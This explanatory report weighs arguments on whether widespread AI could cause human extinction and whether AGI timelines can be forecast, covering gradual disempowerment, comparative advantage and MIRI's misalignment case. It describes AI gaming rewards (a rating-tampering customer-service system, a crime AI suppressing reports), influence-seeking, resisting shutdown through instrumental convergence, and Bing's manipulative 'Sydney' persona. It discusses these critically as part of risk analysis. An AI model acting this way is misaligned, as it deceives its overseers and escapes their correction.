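# Could widespread AI cause human extinction, and can the path to AGI be forecast?

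## What is being asked, and the terms needed

On 8 September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of racing to build self-improving machines, and warned that some of the people doing this work think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, and within days US senators had joined the debate. The debate raised two questions. The first is whether advanced AI, once it is used throughout the economy, the state and daily life, could lead to the death of every human being, or whether people can live with it as they have lived with electricity and the internet. The second is whether anyone can forecast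 how AI will develop and behave, since without some ability to do so, nobody has much basis for answering the first.

Coxon and Hubinger both ruled out extinction from the AI systems available at the time, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Coxon fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. The dispute is therefore about machines that do not exist yet, and people soon began offering percentage estimates about them. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* contains the blunt objection that the people offering these numbers have no framework for assigning them.

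### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction here means the death of every human being. A plague that killed nine people in ten would not be extinction, because the survivors could rebuild. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) retells the stock example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper-clip maximiser. In this thought experiment, a stationery company tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and the AI turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips and the machinery for making them.

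Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose the ability to command resources or steer what happens. For example, AI systems would run the firms, ministries and armed forces, and people would live on whatever allowance those systems paid, with no way to vote for a different arrangement and have it take effect.

Existential catastrophe includes both of these and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make its own overthrow permanently impossible would count, even though everyone would still be alive.

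Since the broader terms contain the narrower ones, anyone whose beliefs are consistent must hold that

P(extinction) ≤ P(extinction or disempowerment) ≤ P(existential catastrophe).

An estimate for one of the broader events is therefore an upper limit on the estimate for extinction, which may be much lower. Suppose one person gives 1% to extinction and 9% to disempowerment without extinction, and another gives 9% and 1%. Both will answer 10% for the two together, though their estimates for extinction differ by a factor of nine.

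The best-known survey question combines extinction with disempowerment. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked about half of them for the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers don't show how much of that probability a respondent assigned to each outcome. Yet Grace and colleagues reported the results under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and captioned the table of answers in the same way. Later papers describe the question differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) includes it in a set of "extinction-risk questions", while *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*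 (2026) treats it as a measure of "existential risk". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes the respondents as estimating "catastrophic outcomes".

"Catastrophic" is probably the most ambiguous of these words. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated AI risks over three rounds. The paper's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is roughly one person in eight thousand worldwide, so an expert could consistently think such an outcome likely and extinction close to impossible.

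Reports of what prominent people believe also mix extinction with other outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, is often quoted as estimating a 10% to 20% risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives this as the chance of extinction, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives it as the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe". Axios also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a vague phrase that may not mean extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares Hubinger's figure for the death of all humans with survey answers that also covered "similarly severe outcomes".

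A forecast can be clear about the event but unclear about the period it covers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects extinction estimates from three researchers. One covers the next decade, one has no stated period, and one covers three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervenes, so the three cannot be compared directly.

Some people do distinguish between these events. The signatories of a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), named only extinction as the risk to reduce. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in the week of Coxon's resignation, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could die as a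 result. He treats the deaths as a possible consequence of losing control, and the death of most people would still not be extinction.

### What "widespread" means

"Widespread AI" can mean at least three things. It can mean that AI has many users, as when a billion people ask a chatbot for recipes, essays and medical advice. It can mean that many copies are running. A trained model is a file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can run as many copies as the hardware allows, each on a different job. Or it can mean that organisations have delegated much authority to AI, letting it pay, hire, sign, prescribe or fire weapons without a person approving each act.

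The number of copies running, the number of users, and the role an AI system is given can vary independently. An AI company could use a hundred thousand copies of a system for its own research and have no outside users. A system with only a dozen users could be part of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

The number of people who use AI affects the risk of extinction only indirectly. Extinction would have to reach everyone, including people who have never used a computer, and a chatbot that only answers questions cannot by itself affect someone who never uses it. Even its users can ignore a bad answer. More users affect the risk by bringing in money for more copies of the AI, and they may also get into the habit of handing decisions over to it.

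Running copies of an AI system can work in parallel and at all hours. Because they share one set of learned numbers, they also share its faults, so an aim that has gone wrong in one copy has quite possibly gone wrong in all of them. In a human workforce, one disloyal employee is only weak evidence that another is disloyal. Copying may also make a system hard to switch off. Axios lists an autonomous system that copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down among the dangers of AI.

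When an AI system has the authority to act, its faulty outputs can have real consequences. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that AI needs no ambitions of its own to cause major harm, since an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can be enough. Also, if AI systems run the power grid, the food supply and the hospitals, and nobody else remembers how, people cannot take that authority back without hurting themselves. Such harm is still some way short of extinction, and much of the dispute is about whether it could go that far.

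The difference between copies and authority also separates two fears that are often raised together. The scenario Coxon fears requires copies but very little diffusion, the process by which an existing technology comes into wide and consequential use. The self-improvement could happen inside a company before the public has seen the system. The fear that AI will gradually displace people is mostly about authority, and that scenario requires a great deal of diffusion.

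### AGI and the words around it

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary between sources. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and its human authors checked it. Grace and colleagues instead asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines working without human help could do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Respondents were asked to judge feasibility, not adoption.

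Grace and colleagues set a much higher bar. Their definition uses "every" where the RAND one uses "most", and it requires the machine to be cheaper as well as better. They also asked a separate group when machines could take over every occupation. That sounds like nearly the same event, but the median date was decades later, and they could not say for certain why. A date for AGI therefore means little unless one knows which definition the forecaster had in mind.

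Sarma and colleagues add that capability, deployment and the transformation of society may each follow their own timeline. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would drop the AGI milestone. In *At a glance*, they summarise one of their essays as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. AGI is also not obviously necessary for extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observes that increasingly capable systems could conceivably cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

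Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. Many narrow systems together could therefore qualify, while an AGI that nobody deployed would not. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects a change perhaps on that scale, spread over decades. His disagreement with people who fear extinction is about speed and control.

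Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and some writers doubt that such a thing is possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the essayist Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. This seems enough to show that "more intelligent" has a usable meaning, but not how far intelligence can rise above human level or how much power each increase brings.

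Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Grace and colleagues presented their respondents with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The paper-clip machine is misaligned in this way. A malfunction occurs when a system pursues the intended aim but fails to achieve it. Misuse occurs when a system does what a malicious person wants. All three can kill people, but they need different remedies.

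### Kinds of forecast

Expert surveys gather estimates from AI researchers, who know the technology but, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents, are not known to be good at forecasting. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. One widely used series is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Models of inputs estimate a date from what goes into AI, such as computing power and investment, and an assumption about how much is enough. Scenarios describe a possible course of events step by step, so that planners can prepare for it without first agreeing on how likely it is. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the estimates of many people, some of whom may be superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

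Many forecasters also start from a reference class, the set of past cases from which they estimate how often something happens. The choice of class can determine the estimate. No new technology has wiped out humanity, so the risk looks low if AI is classed as a new technology. It looks higher if AI is classed with arrivals of more capable species, because some of those drove other species extinct.

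A forecast must name an event, a date and any condition it depends on so that people can check it later. The expert panel behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that two more large democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. With enough such forecasts, one can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about ten of them. One forecast cannot show calibration. Sarma and colleagues say that AGI forecasting lacks the resolved cases needed to test it, and no one would be alive to score an extinction forecast that came true.

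Predicting when AGI will arrive is also different from predicting how it will behave. Someone could correctly predict the year machines match human workers and still have no idea what those machines will do.

### Three positions, and where they part

The displacement position is that AI will take over work, government and defence piece by piece, because it does each job better or more cheaply, until people have no influence over the institutions that keep them alive and may die out. The superintelligence position is that a system far more capable than people would pursue aims nobody chose and kill everyone in the process, by means that nobody foresaw. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* links this position to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The normal-technology position, named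 after Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, is that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its large effects will come slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

Some critics of the extinction claim do not hold the normal-technology position. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, has "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, but says he has never seen anyone carefully explain how it would kill every human being (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

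Sarma and colleagues divide disagreement about AGI into three questions: whether current methods can produce it, how fast capability would rise, and how fast society would change in response. Disagreement about extinction involves more questions.

- How far AI capability can rise above the human level, and how abruptly. The superintelligence position leans heavily on this; the displacement position could survive a slow rise.
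- How quickly capability turns into delegated authority, and whether people can take the authority back.
- Whether developers would notice misaligned aims in time to correct them, which depends on how often AI behaviour surprises the people who build it.
- Whether a powerful AI would have the physical means to kill everyone and, separately, whether anything would lead it to use them.
- What the record of past AI forecasts, with errors in both directions, says about new ones.
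- Whether a stated probability of extinction carries any information. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures too unreliable to inform policy. People who hold the superintelligence position have a related difficulty, since they say that nobody can foresee what the machine will do and are nonetheless confident about how it ends.

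## The case that displacement by widespread AI could end in extinction

The displacement position needs neither a hostile machine nor a sudden jump in capability. Its fullest statement dates from January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states treat people tolerably well largely because they can't run without them, and that AI could end this dependence. The argument consists of six claims:

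1. Large social systems, such as governments and markets, now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
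4. Where a system already rewards conduct that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

### The economy, culture and the state

Most of the argument rests on the influence that people have without trying. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup, even if nobody who supplies it cares about her, because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living and she has money from work that someone wants done. In the United States, consumer spending is fairly steady at about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The two figures overlap, since households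 spend much of what workers earn. In such an economy, people do most of the work and most of the buying.

Only the 60% figure depends directly on people being useful. If AI did all the work and a few thousand owners collected all the income, consumer spending could stay at 70% of GDP while everyone else lived in poverty.

Past machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues, like the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, start from the premise that AI may come to do nearly every kind of mental work, leaving people little to move on to.

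Given that premise, competition drives much of the replacement of people by AI. A company that has a person approve each decision loses business to one that doesn't. Firms can copy an AI for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but little comparable for AI. Students and companies may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon, which makes replacement more likely even before that AI exists.

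In culture, the safeguard is that ideas have always needed living people to carry them. A doctrine that destroyed the community holding it tended to disappear too, which put a rough limit on how harmful a lasting doctrine could be. If AI systems write, spread and read most of what circulates, a doctrine could outlast its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, manipulative character named Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out Sydney-like behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because AI models reproduce it so easily.

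States need their citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. A government that antagonises its own army risks a coup, and individual officers can refuse an order. AI could supply the revenue and much of the force, and it could watch for unrest closely enough to stop a revolt before it starts. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments get their income from oil or similar sources and depend less on what their citizens think. This is their best historical evidence, but I suspect it supports a weaker conclusion than they need, because most citizens of the Gulf's oil monarchies live well despite having little say in government.

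Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to restrain another shifts the burden onto the second. If the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for instance, citizens who once paid for the state would live on its payments, and the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing them. Similarly, a state that polices AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they read. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. None of this requires a conspiracy, since each company, ministry or voter can be following an ordinary incentive.

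### From powerlessness to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, but people live on investments, state payments or a basic income. Most economic activity might eventually consist of AI systems building computing infrastructure for purposes that no person has. They compare the cultural version to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little influence on the surrounding states. If relative disempowerment were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe, though it need not kill anyone.

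Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. This could happen if AI-run firms outbid people for resources that nobody can make more of, such as land, energy and raw materials, so that food becomes more expensive even as most other things become cheaper. It could also happen if people's share of the money keeps shrinking and producers stop making resource-intensive goods for them. Prices of those goods would rise first, and eventually some necessities would be impossible to get. Entertainment might stay abundant, because the thinking needed to make it would cost little.

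Kulveit and colleagues argue for only some of these steps. They explain at length why employers would replace people, and why lost wages would mean lost buying power unless redistribution reached an unprecedented scale. They also give historical reasons to expect that states would neglect people they don't need. The bidding for land follows from ordinary economics once AI-run firms have more money to spend than households do. But they only raise the possibility that supply chains would decay until people could not get food or medicine, and they don't estimate how poor people would have to become before this happened or which goods would become unavailable first.

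Kulveit and colleagues give hardly any argument for the step from disempowerment to the death of every human being. They write in their summary that because the disempowerment would be global and permanent, and because human flourishing takes substantial resources, it "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes." But a few thousand farmers could stay alive on a tiny fraction of the resources that eight billion people need to flourish. Extinction requires that even these farmers lose their land, everywhere, and that nobody with any power gives them the little they need. Kulveit and colleagues themselves compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which have no influence but are alive in very large numbers.

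*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) presents this scenario as a flowchart in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Chin lists the consequence as a loss of autonomy, whereas he lists extinction as the consequence of a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch is more specific about how people would die. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put an "additional 50%" chance on people gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI in a way that kills them all, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination. He placed most of that probability, 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. These numbers are only his belief, and I wouldn't put much weight on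 them. But his mechanism does address a real gap in the argument, because pollution can also kill people who don't need to buy food and so might survive poverty. The process requires automated industries that can sustain themselves without people, because otherwise the damage would shut the industries down too.

### What comparative advantage does and does not guarantee

The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that people would still have paid work however capable AI became, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because every hour she spends typing is an hour lost to surgery. Similarly, AI would do the work where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people.

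Suppose a person needs to earn $2 an hour to survive, while AI does the same work for $0.50 an hour and anyone can run another copy at that price. No employer will then pay the person more than $0.50 an hour. The person still gains from trade, because 50 cents is better than nothing, but cannot live on it. The secretary keeps her job because there is only one surgeon, and any hour the surgeon spends typing is an hour not spent operating. AI doesn't face this trade-off, because anyone can run another copy to do the typing for 50 cents an hour.

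*On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point using the example of horses. People still keep horses for entertainment, but there are far fewer horses than before the car. No law of economics ensures that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay above any particular level.

The $2 cost of survival would fall too, because AI would make food cheaper to produce. Suppose $1.60 of it pays for other people's labour, at $2 an hour, and $0.40 pays for land and energy. If AI does that labour at a quarter of the price, the $1.60 becomes $0.40 and survival costs $0.80. The person is still $0.30 short, entirely because AI labour has not made land and energy cheaper. If demand from AI firms also doubles the price of land and energy, survival costs $1.20 and the person is $0.70 short. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* similarly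 argues that wages could fall this low if production depends on something essential that nobody can quickly make more of.

Scarce computing power has the opposite effect. Suppose there aren't enough chips to meet demand, and an hour of AI time that could do the person's job for $0.50 would earn $10 designing drugs. Its owner won't rent it out for less than $10, so an employer would pay a person up to $10 for the job, which is plenty to live on.

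The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) derives a general version of this result. He finds that as computing power grows, wages approach what the computing needed to reproduce human work could earn in its best other use. He also finds that labour's share of GDP goes to zero, though this need not mean destitution. Wages of $60 are 60% of a $100 economy and 0.6% of a $10,000 economy, and they could buy the same food in both. In his model, output eventually grows in proportion to computing power, so each extra chip is worth as much as the last and wages settle at some level, which may or may not be enough to live on. If the supply of land were fixed, extra chips would be worth less and less, and wages would fall too.

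Much therefore depends on how scarce computing remains. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that AGIs would face constraints just as human geniuses do, so comparative advantage would still apply. One reader replied that the strength of the constraint matters. There is only one of each human expert, and training a replacement takes a lot of resources, whereas chips are easier to multiply. I expect comparative advantage to protect wages while demand for chips exceeds supply, but much less if supply catches up.

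### Who owns the machines

The example so far assumes that people live on their wages alone. A person survives if

wage + other income ≥ cost of survival.

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year at $0.50 an hour earns $1,000, but needs $4,000 at the original subsistence level of $2 an hour. Shares worth $60,000 that return 5% a year would cover the missing $3,000, as would a state payment. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* describes a pessimistic view, common among technologists, in which wages fall below subsistence but people still survive, though only on welfare paid by the rich owners of AI.

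*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's self-described rough notes on the paper, mainly objects that AI would probably make a small number of people extremely powerful, not take power from everyone. The critic argues that people own the capital, so they receive all the income if AI systems earn no wages. If AI systems do earn wages, states can tax them heavily and give the money to people. The critic also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if each could ask a truthful, superintelligent assistant where things were heading. Supposing that developers can make AI do what people want, the critic guesses that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

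If the critic is right, the argument is mostly no longer about extinction, because humanity is not extinct while a few thousand owners and their families are alive, however many other people die.

Jan Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than it looks. It is hard to hold the right assets when the economy is changing radically. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people who live on either need the state to keep protecting their interests. Formal ownership can also stop giving the owner control. Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit thinks the heads of large institutions are often closer to servants than to masters,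 and an AI that works for an institution may not work for its head.

Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later British kings gave up their powers partly because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. I think this is right, and it makes the example fit violent takeover better than gradual displacement. The example is also a poor precedent for extinction, since the British monarchy survived its loss of power and even kept its palaces.

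The critic tries to construct a story in which everyone dies. The story requires many decades of cultural change, in which people come to see AI as a worthy successor to humanity, or treat warnings of their own deaths as personal attacks and prefer AI systems that tell them otherwise. The critic finds it hard to believe that people would not see this coming and try hard to stop it.

Readers raised a similar difficulty in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. One expected some favourable features of today's world to last, and so thought power would more likely end up with a few people or with plainly misaligned AI. One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could arise even if those features largely held, and expected limits on the rights of AI systems to give way first. The same author conceded that there is too little in the paper about how gradual disempowerment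 relates to AI takeover, and said that gradual disempowerment matters partly because it makes a takeover more likely. That claim is more modest than the claim that displacement alone would cause extinction, and I find it easier to believe. The reader still could not see why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people, and asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, that ends with AI systems pursuing values no person holds while the remaining humans slowly starve.

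### Earlier versions of the argument

The critics' confidence in owners depends on AI advisers telling those owners the truth. In *What failure looks like* (2019), as quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, Paul Christiano describes how that could go wrong without anyone noticing at first. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. Suppose a city trains an AI to reduce reported crime. The AI may learn to discourage reports because that is easier than preventing crimes, and the figures will improve either way. With enough such systems in charge of enough things, the measurements look good while the things people care about get worse. Christiano also warns that training can produce influence-seeking patterns of behaviour, which can come to dominate a system and cause it to break down suddenly.

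The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, doesn't require any AI to seek influence. A company could replace its whole staff with an AI that does exactly what the company asks. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that even very capable readers avoid the argument by treating it as a retelling of Christiano's story.

Several readers nevertheless doubt that the scenario works if each AI faithfully serves its owner. People don't want to end up poor or dead, so they would ask their AI what was going to happen, hear the bad news and ask for help in preventing it. Another reader answered that people also want not to have their beliefs questioned, so an AI that respects that wish is doing what its owner wants, even if the owner ends up worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, examines related cases in which AI distorts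 a person's view of reality or leads them to judgements that are not authentically their own. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that departs from human values, more and more important work could drift away from what people value. The study also says that the disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything one person experiences in a conversation.

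Kulveit and colleagues summarise Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) as arguing that evolutionary pressures generally favour selfish species, probably including future AIs, and that this may lead to human extinction. Natural selection occurs whenever things copy themselves or are copied by others, and differ in ways that affect how many copies are made. Even a small advantage is enough for one kind to become the majority. If one kind of AI starts as 1% of all copies and multiplies 10% faster than the rest each round, it outnumbers them by the 49th round. This can happen without anyone choosing it, whether the advantage comes from doing better work or from being harder to switch off.

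However, the traits that selection favours depend on who does the selecting. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and dogs mostly obey them. As long as customers and regulators decide which AI systems get copied, obedience, or at least the appearance of it, should be an advantage. Displacement could change this because people without money can't influence selection as customers. If AI-run firms bought most AI services, traits useful to those firms would spread, whether or not they were good for people. Hendrycks's argument therefore seems much stronger once people have lost economic influence, but it isn't an easy explanation of how they lose it.

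The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI risk, a single abrupt disaster, with "accumulative" risk, in which many lesser harms weaken society until some event causes it to collapse permanently. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), her "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. Each of these makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust official information will handle an epidemic badly, and the epidemic will damage an economy that was already unstable.

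Chin offers the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for such a failure. One large sell order, followed by selling from high-speed trading programs, helped to erase almost $1 trillion in market value. Automated trading had taken years to spread, but the crash took minutes, which supports Kasirzadeh's claim that gradual adoption can lead to sudden failure. The crash is weaker evidence that such a failure would be irreversible, because prices rebounded within half an hour. Even an irreversible collapse of society would leave survivors, so extinction would require something else to kill them.

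### Conflict and resistance

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a critique of these scenarios in August 2026. He mainly objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes things worse. For example, replacing workers gives companies money, which buys political influence, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Real societies also have feedback that slows change. Workers who are replaced get angry and organise, and governments respond with laws that make replacement harder. Jedlička thinks the scenarios leave this out because they treat society as passively shaped by technology.

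His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He sees similar resistance to AI beginning in hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the protections that the Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, demanded in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. He imagines a political split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs to it.

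Countries would also go different ways. The European Union has strong labour protections, China's Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects paths that branch and sometimes reverse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect a global and permanent disempowerment. He also thinks that fear of advanced AI could change its course before it arrives. In what he calls a "social singularity", people act as though the machines were already on the way and react strongly enough to redirect or stop the work, which would help prevent the predicted disaster.

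The charge that Kulveit and colleagues consider only reinforcing feedback is a little unfair. They discuss whether the economy, culture and the state could hold one another in check, and argue that attempts to do so may backfire. They also discuss revolution, and argue that AI surveillance and automated forces could prevent it. They propose remedies, including limits on AI ownership of assets, taxes on AI revenue and better democratic processes, and believe that intervention is still possible. Jedlička knows about the passage on revolution but considers it peripheral. I think he is right that the paper never describes a serious struggle that people might win. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a related objection, that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond.

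Time helps only if people still have some leverage when they decide to resist. Film and television writers could make demands by striking in 2023 because the studios could not produce scripts without them. A union whose members AI had already replaced would have nothing to withhold. Mutinies would likewise lose their force once most soldiers are machines. Resistance therefore has to come fairly early, but relative disempowerment might not provoke it early, because it would look like prosperity, and people rarely riot about their share of influence while their incomes are rising.

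Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it opposed. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that societies which corrected themselves in the past may not manage it when faced with something cognitively superior. He concludes that a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely than the gradual scenarios imply, which seems right to me. It's less clear that this makes extinction less likely to the same degree, because armed conflict is one of the causes on Critch's list, and a struggle over AI between well-armed states, or within one, could lead to it.

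## The case that a superintelligent AI would act in ways no one foresees

Displacement could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, worry instead that nobody will know how to make a superintelligent AI pursue what its owners want. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) makes the same case more briefly. It argues that training rewards performance, so it leaves a system with aims that nobody chose. Those aims diverge from human ones when the system gains options it lacked in training. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown. The essay concludes that a system far more capable than people would come into conflict with them and win.

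### How training could produce the wrong aims

Engineers train a modern AI by choosing a measure of performance and running an algorithm that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs score well. They don't write aims into it the way they would write a rule into tax software. The score depends only on behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service AI on the ratings that customers give it. The result could be a system that aims to solve customers' problems, or one that aims to get high ratings. During training the two act alike, because solving problems is the only way to get high ratings. If the company later gives the system access to the ratings database, the second kind can give itself perfect scores and ignore the customers.

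MIRI compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it didn't give them the goal of leaving descendants. It gave them drives such as a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food.

The paper-clip maximiser is a story about choosing a bad goal, which AI researchers call a failure of outer alignment. MIRI thinks inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all, is more fundamental. On this view, developers are far from able to build a machine that faithfully pursues the goal of making paper clips, and the machine they do build will pursue a goal they never considered.

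An obvious weakness of the evolutionary comparison is that nobody supervised evolution. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, while people control much of the process that produces AI. He finds it plausible that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training would help a lot. MIRI concedes that deep learning is less random than natural selection, but says that both find simple solutions first and build on them. The comparison shows that a system's aims can differ from its training target, but it is much weaker evidence of how far they would differ if developers were looking for the difference.

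### Why many different aims lead to the same behaviour

Even if nobody can say what goals a superintelligent AI would have, some of its behavior may be predictable. The main argument for this is instrumental convergence, an idea that Bostrom developed. Some things are useful for almost any goal, including money, computing power, staying switched on and keeping the goal one already has. For example, an AI whose goal is to prove theorems and an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill would both do worse if someone turned them off.

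A small calculation shows why this requires no instinct for self-preservation. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 5% chance if its operators shut it down, and there is a 20% chance that they will. Its overall chance is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%.

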